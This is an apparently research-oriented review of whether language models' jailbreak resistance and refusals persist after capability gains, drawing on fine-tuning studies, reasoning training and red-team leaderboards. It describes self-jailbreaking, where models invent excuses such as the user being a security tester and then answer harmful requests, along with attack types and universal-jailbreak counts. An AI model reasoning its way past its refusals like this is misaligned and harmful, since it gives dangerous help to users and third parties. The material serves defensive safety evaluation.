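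The correlation between resistance to jailbreaks, measured by that average, and scores on two knowledge tests was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to be safer. The larger sample supports a modest benefit from capability, with a plausible range for the correlation of 0.03 to 0.60. But the attacks were fixed, and the increase from 0.08 to 0.34 could be due to chance.

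Small samples are a particular danger in this research. Wang and colleagues first saw an apparent trade-off between two other safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Why different models cannot show that alignment survived

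Suppose that attack success depends on a model's capability $x$ and on the amount of safety training $s$ it has received:

$$S = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma s.$$

If researchers plot success against capability alone, the slope they see will be about

$$\beta + \gamma g,$$

where $g$ is how much safety training tends to increase with each unit of capability. Let each unit of capability raise attack success by 5 points, and each unit of safety training lower it by 15. If developers add one unit of safety training for every unit of capability, success will fall by 10 points per unit across the models. The plot will suggest that capability makes models safer, when it actually makes them easier to attack.

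This worry is realistic because a more capable successor usually comes with new safety training. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of safety training, since companies rarely disclose it. They looked for trends within model families to reduce the problem, but a company can change its training methods between releases.

Wang and colleagues show that models of similar capability can differ widely in safety. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and scored 46.7% and 50.0% on a hard science test, but they scored 0.78 and 0.39 on a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks, where 1 is the safest possible score. Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed considerably in their resistance to jailbreaks, even after allowing for capability. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability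 and resistance was positive for some companies and negative for others.

Even with better statistics, comparing models of different sizes can't show whether one model's safety behavior survives a capability gain. Even in a family as uniform as Pythia, developers train each model from scratch, then apply any safety training to the finished model. The large model therefore learns its own refusals instead of carrying over the small model's. In the same way, a survey of people of different ages can't show whether one person's memory has declined.

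A low attack success rate on a successor model is evidence that the model is robust, but it doesn't show whether the original safety behavior lasted through the new training or the developer damaged it and then repaired it. The difference matters if the next capability gain comes without a repair, for example when a customer trains the model further or gives it more time to reason.

Comparisons across models are better for predicting whether a company's safety training method will keep working on its next, more capable model. To find out whether a particular model's safety behavior survives a change, researchers have to attack that model before and after the change.

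## Studies of the same model before and after further training

In the simplest before-and-after studies, researchers train a safety-trained model further on a subject such as mathematics or code, then repeat the safety tests. If the extra training contains no safety data, any damage to the model's safety behavior remains when they test it again.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

By 2023, companies were letting customers train models further on their own data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this affected Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5.

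A small amount of deliberately harmful training data removed most of the refusals. Ordinary, harmless instruction-following data also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models partly forgot their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful conflicted with training them to be harmless.

General instruction-following is only a loose example of a capability gain, but training on mathematics has a similar effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on grade-school math problems substantially weakened safety behavior in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on as few as 100 harmless examples can sometimes raise the attack success rate to its maximum. The paper argues that the training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that makes the model refuse harmful requests. This would explain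 why refusals are easy to lose and to restore.

Some apparent losses of safety may be counting errors. Many testers detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but a model may refuse in different words after further training. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used a language model as the judge because phrase matching undercounts refusals by an amount that depends on the model's style.

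### Self-jailbreaking after reasoning training

Reasoning training can weaken safety behavior far more. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science or code. They asked 313 harmful questions without using a jailbreak. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time after it.

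The original models understood the questions and refused them, so the reasoning models had lost safety behavior. A new ability to read the requests can't explain the change, as it can with coded requests. One of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, came from training the chat model Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on only 1,000 worked problems. It gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the questions.

The judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 1 as harmful, even vague guidance. The results are therefore better evidence that the models stopped refusing than that they gave dangerous help.

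Yong and Bach use the term self-jailbreaking for cases in which a model's own reasoning leads it to answer a harmful request instead of refusing. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though the user hadn't suggested this. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so they can't explain all of them. The researchers searched the s1.1 training data for common phrases of this sort and found none, so the excuses didn't come directly from that data.

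The models could still identify harmful questions. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same questions as safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

The researchers looked for a cause by measuring two patterns in the internal signals of s1.1-7B. One tracked the model's tendency to comply, and the other tracked its assessment of how harmful the request was. At the end of a harmful question, before any reasoning, the first pattern already pointed strongly toward compliance in s1.1-7B but strongly against it in the original Qwen model. Reasoning training had apparently made the model more compliant in general.

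The excuses then added to this. In 102 hand-checked cases, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. They compared how the original and rewritten sentences changed the internal signals, on a scale with no natural unit.

| Sentence in the reasoning | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| With the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
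| Rewritten without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse probably caused the difference. In another experiment, artificially strengthening the signal for perceived harm just after an excuse made the model refuse more often. These results are good evidence that excuses contribute to harmful answers, but the detailed analysis mostly concerns one 7-billion-parameter model.

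### How well 50 safety examples repaired the damage

Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 problems. The new version refused over 95% of plain harmful requests and did about as well as the earlier one on science and mathematics. They did the same with a Llama 3 8B model. The table shows attack success rates with and without the 50 examples.

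| Test | Qwen, without | Qwen, with | Llama, without | Llama, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Three attacks on the same requests | 85.4% to 92.1% | 14.3% to 16.8% | 87.2% to 93.8% | 14.4% to 17.2% |
| A separate collection of jailbreaks | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The Qwen model gave harmful answers three to four times as often under attack as it did to plain requests. A developer who tested it only with plain requests would conclude that it was almost fully repaired. The excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of the new model's safe answers, but the model was less compliant and refused anyway.

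The table has no attack results for the original Qwen and Llama models, so we can't tell whether the repaired models are less robust than they were before reasoning training or whether the originals had the same weaknesses.

More safety examples of the same kind would probably not help much against jailbreaks. A Llama model trained with all 1,000 examples from the safety dataset still had an attack success rate of 21.4% on a separate collection of jailbreaks. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety data needs to include attacks.

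Safety data can also make a model refuse too much, as happened to one of the models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* after training on this same dataset. Training on fifty examples may cause less of this excess refusal, but science and mathematics tests can't measure it.

### Training with a checkable reward

How a developer teaches a model to reason may matter more than the subject. Models such as s1.1-7B learn from worked solutions by supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model instead writes its own solutions, and a program rewards it only if the final answer is correct or the code runs properly.

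In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. They tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 harmful prompts before and after each kind of training. On average, the share of harmful answers rose by 24.8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning. They concluded that reinforcement learning with a checkable reward maintains safety behavior.

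The individual results are less reassuring. The table shows harmful answers to the largest prompt set (1,000 prompts) and scores on two mathematics tests for the four versions of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct.

| Version | Harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| Checkable reward | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| Supervised (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
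| Supervised (s1.1-32B) | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

Harmful answers also became more common after reinforcement learning, and the rise of 5.8 points is too large to attribute to chance. The rate barely changed on the four smaller sets of prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the rate on the large set rose from 14.3% to 17.1%, which could be due to chance.

The average hides this because three of the six reinforcement learning comparisons started from models not tuned as chat assistants. One of these, Qwen2.5 Math 7B, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the large set before training and 38.0% afterwards. The model did improve, but it had little safety behavior that training could have weakened.

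Reinforcement learning barely changed the 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised its AIME score by at least 40 points. Reinforcement learning may have preserved most refusals because it changed the model so little. Two other models did improve a lot when reinforcement learning used a checkable reward, with one rising from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500, but neither had chat training. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same chat model and train until the capability gains matched.

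Both studies found that supervised fine-tuning increased harmful answers. Cho and colleagues used a stricter judge than Yong and Bach, one that ignores vague answers, and still found that the s1.1 training raised harmful answers about fivefold.

The two studies seem to conflict on reinforcement learning, because Yong and Bach also found self-jailbreaking in two models whose final training used only that method. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, may not contradict the other study, because Nvidia built it on a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which could have caused the damage. The conflict is harder to resolve for the second model, UniReason, although Yong and Bach list its starting point only as "Qwen3", which doesn't show how much safety training it had.

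### The covariance theorem

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when training on a checkable reward should leave safety unchanged. They treat each answer as following one of several broad paths that the model's text could take. For a given input, the original model takes path $r$ with probability $p(r)$. An answer on that path earns the reward with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$.

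Training raises the average reward but charges the model a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from its original behavior. The best possible trade-off multiplies the probability of each path by a weight:

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}.$$

The averages here are over the original model's paths, and dividing by $\mathbb{E}[w]$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Paths that earn the reward more often become more likely, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger. The average safety after training is therefore $\mathbb{E}[sw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Subtracting the original average, $\mathbb{E}[s]$, gives

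$$\text{change in safety} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sw]-\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The covariance is positive if the rewarded paths tend to be the safer ones and negative if they tend to be less safe. If it is zero, safety doesn't change, however much the model's success improves.

Suppose there are two equally likely paths and $\beta$ is 1.

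| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 2.72 | 1 |
| New probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The mean weight is 1.86 and the covariance is −0.215, so average safety falls from 0.75 by 0.215/1.86, or about 0.12, to about 0.63. Training favored path A for being successful, and path A happened to be less safe, so safety fell even though training never penalized safe answers.

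Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward avoids this problem. If no answer to a harmful request can earn a reward for mathematics, all the weights for that request are equal, the covariance is zero, and the model should refuse as before.

However, the theorem describes an ideal model that adjusts its behavior on each input separately. A real model uses the same weights for every input, so training it on mathematics can change how it responds to a harmful request that wasn't in the training data. The theorem doesn't cover this effect.

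Cho and colleagues also used a very weak penalty in their experiments, setting $\beta$ to 0.001 for the larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. With either value in the two-path example, the ideal model would take path A almost every time and safety would fall to 0.5. If the real models changed little, it was probably because training stopped long before they reached the ideal, not because the penalty prevented larger changes.

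For cases where the covariance isn't zero, Cho and colleagues derive a limit on how far safety can move:

$$|\text{change in safety}| \le \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{p^*(r)}{p(r)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the limit is 0.46, about four times the actual change. With a very small $\beta$, the limit rises to 1 and rules out nothing, because safety is a probability and cannot change by more than 1.

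The limit also applies to each input separately, which matters when someone is attacking the model. Suppose training leaves safety unchanged on 990 of 1,000 inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other ten. The average drop is 0.005, which an ordinary test would miss, but an attacker who finds one of the ten inputs can exploit the full drop of 0.5. The experiments could not reliably detect such cases because they mostly used harmful prompts without any attack.

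### Replications and a counterexample

In a later study, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) filled some of these gaps. They trained four chat models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or code, using both methods on each model. They tested refusals of plain requests and of known jailbreaks, along with traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction.

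They also counted a behavior as unchanged only if the data ruled out a shift of more than five percentage points in either direction. Results could also be inconclusive. This is stricter than the usual practice of reporting no change when a difference isn't statistically significant, since a small test may be too imprecise to detect a real difference.

| Across 60 results | Supervised fine-tuning | Checkable reward |
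|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Unchanged | 32 | 47 |
| Changed | 18 | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 10 |

All three changes after reinforcement learning occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, and one was an improvement in its resistance to jailbreaks. These results support Cho and colleagues' finding and extend it to jailbreaks, though only for a fixed attack suite.

Supervised fine-tuning did less damage when Elcock and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model. On two of the models, the average shift fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with the strongest penalty. The penalty limits all changes, not only harmful ones, so it also reduced some improvements.

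Elcock and colleagues also saw some behaviors get worse early in training and then partly recover, but the models' internal signals kept moving away from the original. A model's test score can therefore recover without its internal state doing the same, and nobody has shown whether the recovered behavior is as hard to break as it was before.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a case in which a checkable reward did weaken refusals. The study used two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pre-training. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on text about harmful situations and how to respond to them. Both then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which trained them to refuse. After fine-tuning, the two versions scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general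 ability and instruction following.

The researchers then rewarded both versions for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 59% in each. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the version trained on web text and by 6.1 points in the other.

The reward had nothing to do with harmful requests, so under the zero-covariance argument neither version should have changed. The loss must have come from spillover, which may have been larger than in the other studies because this small model had to learn the task almost from scratch, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already scored 95.5% on grade-school mathematics. Neither study tested this explanation.

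The two versions looked the same before the reward training, so no test of plain refusals at that stage would have shown which one would better retain its refusals. This is the more troubling result for before-and-after testing. Lu and colleagues didn't attack the models then, so we don't know whether an attack would have revealed the difference.

The protection may not carry over to commercial models. In a test with a different kind of further training, adding the same amount of safety text after 4 trillion tokens of pre-training made a difference of only about 0.5 points. The protected version also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were.

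A deployed model may go through several rounds of training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, and reports that the loss of safety behavior compounds substantially over successive rounds. He compared two remedies. Mixing safety examples back into the training lowered Mistral's attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's, but raised refusals of harmless but borderline requests by 53.4 points. Training the model to match the original model's output probabilities lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised these refusals by only 5.1 points.

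The second remedy came much closer to preserving the original behavior. Attacks succeeded far less often after the first, but the resulting model also refused far more requests of all kinds.

Developers can also prepare a model for later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training designed to reach weights that can change slightly with little harm to safety. A Mistral model and a Qwen model trained this way kept more of their safety behavior during later training on ordinary instructions.

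### Similar averages can hide opposite changes

Most of these studies used plain requests or a few known jailbreaks. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on a wider range of attacks, using 35 tests in seven categories. Averaged over three pairs, the attack success rate was 45.5% for the non-reasoning models and 42.5% for the reasoning models, which suggests reasoning training made little difference.

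The separate categories look nothing like the average. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

| Kind of attack | Tests | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated multi-step attack | 1 | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| Unusual text after the request | 1 | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Role-play | 17 | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Conflicting instructions | 6 | 52.0% | 52.6% |
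| Hidden control codes | 2 | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Requests for malicious software | 4 | 89.5% | 64.2% |
| Requests for harmful web code | 4 | 37.2% | 0.0% |

R1 was much better at refusing openly malicious requests for code but far more vulnerable to the automated attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that ordinary models may ignore strange text at the end of a prompt, while a reasoning model tries to interpret it and ends up following it. If so, this is another capability-gated attack, but they did not test the explanation.

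Whether attack success rose or fell overall from V3 to R1 depends on how the results are averaged. Krishna and colleagues weight each test equally, so the 17 role-play tests make up almost half of the total. By that measure, attack success fell from 39.1% to 34.9%. If each of the seven categories is weighted equally instead, it rose from 38.2% to 46.7%.

The largest changes are based on the least data, since two categories contained only one test each. The published rates for the automated attack are all multiples of 1/27, so they probably come from 27 answers per model. A rise from 1 success to 22 is too large to be chance, but a single test is weak evidence about other attacks of the same type.

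The pairs don't isolate the effect of reasoning training either. The ordinary Qwen model was a coding specialist. The Llama pair compared Meta's ordinary model, with 70 billion parameters, to Nvidia's reasoning model, with 49 billion. The automated attack's success rate was lower on the reasoning model in that pair, at 25.9% compared with 48.1%. Reasoning training evidently doesn't always make a model vulnerable to this attack, and differences in safety training may explain the contrast.

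### Giving the same model more time to reason

Researchers can avoid imperfect pairs by changing only how long a finished model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, varying both the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack or the number of tries.

Many of the tasks had clear rules. In one set, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with any text. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Success was unambiguous, so judge errors were not a concern. Longer reasoning drove attack success toward zero mainly on tasks like these.

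This is strong evidence that reasoning helps a model follow a clear instruction under attack, but weaker evidence that it helps a model refuse, since requests for harmful help were the main exception. The paper also introduces an attack meant to make a model reason less, so a developer can't assume that a model will always use the reasoning time it has.

Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, more robust, provided that the attacker had no access to the reasoning steps.

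These results seem to contradict the work on self-jailbreaking, in which models reasoned their way into harmful answers. Yong and Bach cite an earlier finding that some reasoning models became substantially safer when researchers stopped them from reasoning. Both findings could hold if extra reasoning makes a model safer when it uses the steps to apply its rules, and less safe when it uses them to justify breaking those rules. This would fit what McDonald and colleagues call the "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust.

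Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, so their experiments can't test this explanation. Running s1.1-7B and its repaired version at several reasoning lengths would test it directly. If the explanation is right, more reasoning should make s1.1-7B comply more often and the repaired version refuse more often.

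## Red-teaming of released models from one generation to the next

Outside testers usually attack each new commercial model as the company sells it and compare the result with earlier releases, because they can rarely change one thing about a model and attack it again. These tests cover the systems people use, and some involve skilled human attackers. But the filters around a model often change along with its abilities and safety training.

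### Expert time needed to break a system

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of government tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems released up to October 2025. The Institute's red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. They found at least one in every system they tested, so the time it took to find one is the more informative measure.

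In one comparison, red-teamers attacked two leading systems released six months apart, asking for help with biological misuse. They broke the older system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

The roughly 40-fold difference comes from a single search on each system, and search times depend partly on luck. If both systems were equally hard to break, and finding a jailbreak were like waiting for a random event, the newer system would still take at least 42 times as long in about 2% of such comparisons. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, especially since the public weakness was no longer enough. But the Institute kept both systems anonymous, so they may not be successive models from one company.

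The improvement is also specific to biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies (2025) reported that the same model could take 5 hours to break for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful ones.

Hours of expert effort may become harder to compare as attackers get better tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

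### Four flagship models under the same attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, drew 1,000 combinations of them at random, and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers screened each combination on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

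The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found and what it would cost an attacker with their software to find one by random search. The $14,000 lower limit comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Cost to find one, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 |
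| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over 14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over 14,000 |

The low costs are based on an attacker who guesses combinations at random. The expert didn't tailor combinations to any model, but 77% of them worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

The zeros are less conclusive. More than 100 million combinations of the techniques were possible. If 0.3% of them worked on Claude Fable 5, there would be over 300,000 universal jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Timm and colleagues also used a large but fixed attack suite, leaving out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because these cost too much to run at this scale. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defense can pass fixed attacks and still fail badly against an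 adaptive one.

The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models. On 600 answers that people had labeled, it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. Answers were checked for specificity and relevance but not accuracy, so the counts don't measure how much real help an attacker would get.

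### Later tests

FAR.AI has since tested other models individually. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that this Moonshot AI model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, and up to 99.4% under one simple, fixed attack.

The security company Gray Swan runs the same private tests on each new release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

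| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but by a factor of about two to four rather than a hundred. The tests covered newer models and counted individual successes instead of attacks that work on most requests. The apparent gap between companies depends a good deal on which of these is counted.

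In a public contest that Gray Swan held the same month, people attacked 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Successors and their predecessors on the same tests

Timm and colleagues also tested the preceding models from three of the four companies. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the successors to these two models. This is reassuring about all four models, but it can't show whether resistance changed, because a successor could be several times easier or harder to break than its predecessor and still score zero on both lists of attacks.

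When the expert chose the combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number was similar or greater on Grok 4.5, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. A single safety score would not show that resistance improved only in biology.

Even the improvement in biology may be smaller than it looks. A combination that worked on 76% of requests against the old model and 74% against the new one would drop off the list. The judge also missed about a third of real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67% and fail to qualify. Ten attacks did qualify on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, but the count is clearly sensitive to the threshold. Average success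 rates for each domain would be a better way to compare two versions.

Sometimes an old attack still works on a new model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without any changes. Across the domains tested, low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The older model already had this weakness, so the gain in capability didn't create it, but the gain also didn't protect the new model from an attack that was public before its release.

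Developers publish their own comparisons between model versions in the system cards or model cards that accompany a release. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that a comparison with the previous version can show improvement without showing that either version is secure. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, which is a problem for comparisons that reuse old figures. SecureBio now regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless.

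Between early October and early November 2026, most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A tester who compared a successor with that model's launch results could mistake this later adjustment for a difference between generations. Testing both models in the same week avoids the problem.

### Capability or investment

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI both attribute the differences between systems mainly to the effort that companies put into defenses. Their best evidence is that bypassing a single model's safeguards takes hours for one kind of request and minutes for another. General capability can't explain this difference, because the model is equally capable in both cases. The monitoring that some companies have added specifically for biological misuse can explain it. Biological misuse may also be easier to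 block, because fewer harmless requests resemble it.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2$ = 0.097). The correlation is therefore about 0.31 in magnitude, close to the 0.34 that Wang and colleagues found across 41 models. This weak correlation doesn't rule out a modest effect.

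Rankings by F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products, show that similarly capable models can differ widely in security. In July 2026, the latest flagship models averaged between roughly 38% and 53% on performance, but their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 (F5 Labs, 2026). A month later, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) placed Grok 4.5 last.

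A later model from the same developer, Grok 4.7 High, rose to third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with a score of 93.31. A rise this large within a few versions looks more like the result of new defenses than a by-product of greater ability. But the comparison is imperfect. The model's name suggests that it ran with a high reasoning setting, which Timm and colleagues say generally makes models harder to jailbreak, and F5 Labs may have changed its attacks between the tests.

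Timm and colleagues add that the two companies whose models withstood the attacks had spent more than a year improving several layers of defense. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defenses with ChatGPT Agent that July. The methods are public, so other companies could adopt them without first building a more capable model.

However, nobody has measured how much companies invest in defenses, and companies don't publish the figures. Those with the most resources can afford both strong models and strong safeguards. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for both capability and security when it joined the F5 Labs board. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that capability alone makes a system secure, but not to say how much capability contributes when a company also invests in defenses.

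### How filters can hide a weaker model

Most of these results describe whole systems, filters included. The earlier formula for attack success multiplied the probability of understanding a request, $U$, by the probability of then complying, $C$. For a released system, there is a third factor, $F$, the probability that the filters fail to stop an exchange in which the model complied:

$$S_{\text{system}} = U \times C \times F.$$

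The next table uses invented figures for an older system and its successor.

| | Understands | Complies once it understands | Filters fail | Success against model alone | Success against system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 18% | 9% |
| Successor | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 38% | 1.9% |

A red team attacking the public systems would see the success rate fall from 9% to 1.9%. The model's own compliance has doubled, but better filters more than offset this increase.

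SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's model that had the same weights but different safeguards. One version lacked the biological classifiers that normally surround the model. On a set of requests about evading biological screening, an early form of this version rarely refused, unlike earlier pre-release models tested without classifiers, such as GPT-6 Astra. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment.

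A tester with access only to the production system would have seen it refuse every request, with no sign of a problem. SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

This is direct evidence that filters can hide weak refusals, but it does not show that a capability gain caused the weakness. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability, with no clear jump, and the early version may not have finished its safety training. The result also comes from one set of requests. Testers would have to attack the updated model without its classifiers to find out whether its restored refusals are robust, and Yong and Bach's partly repaired models suggest that they might not be.

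Filters can also fall behind the model, the parity problem that Wei and colleagues described. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system may therefore be easier to attack if its defenses don't also improve.

Other parts of a product, such as the interface, can also affect how often attacks succeed. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers, for example whether a password found in public code is real. These models can't refuse, so the study doesn't measure safety behavior, and its comparisons between versions can't show whether refusals persisted. But it tested one OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, through two interfaces. Attackers got the wrong answer they wanted in 88.2% of cases through the decision interface and 76.5% through ordinary chat. Allowing the model to reason in chat lowered the figure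 to 59.9%. The weights were presumably the same each time, so a before-and-after test that also switched interfaces could show a change of this size even if the model hadn't changed.

Comparisons between companies have the same difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated attacker could do with each model, but it can't show whether a commercial model itself refuses better than an open one, since the developer's filters may account for the difference.

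### Separating the model from its safeguards

The most direct evidence would come from testing the old and new models with the same filters, and again with none. In the invented example, placing the older model behind the successor's filters would lower its attack success rate to 0.9%, below the successor's 1.9%, so the apparent improvement would become a decline in robustness. This swap is valid only if the filters perform equally well on both models' text. Monitors that read a model's internal signals are harder to swap because developers train them on a particular model.

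Outside testers need the company's help to remove the filters, which OpenAI gave SecureBio. SecureBio also received a version without the filters or the model's own safeguards. Testers can use such a version to check whether the model understands a disguised request at all.

When testers can't remove the filters, the company could record which layer stopped each attack. But if a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, nobody learns how the model would have answered. The company could fill this gap by privately passing blocked requests to the model and saving the answers for the testers.

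Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone can run two generations without filters and attack both. For closed systems, testers with only public access can try harmful requests that the strongest filters don't cover. If resistance rises for biology but falls for most other subjects, better biology filters are a plausible explanation. But safety training can also favor one subject over another, so this pattern would justify asking for a test without filters but couldn't replace one.

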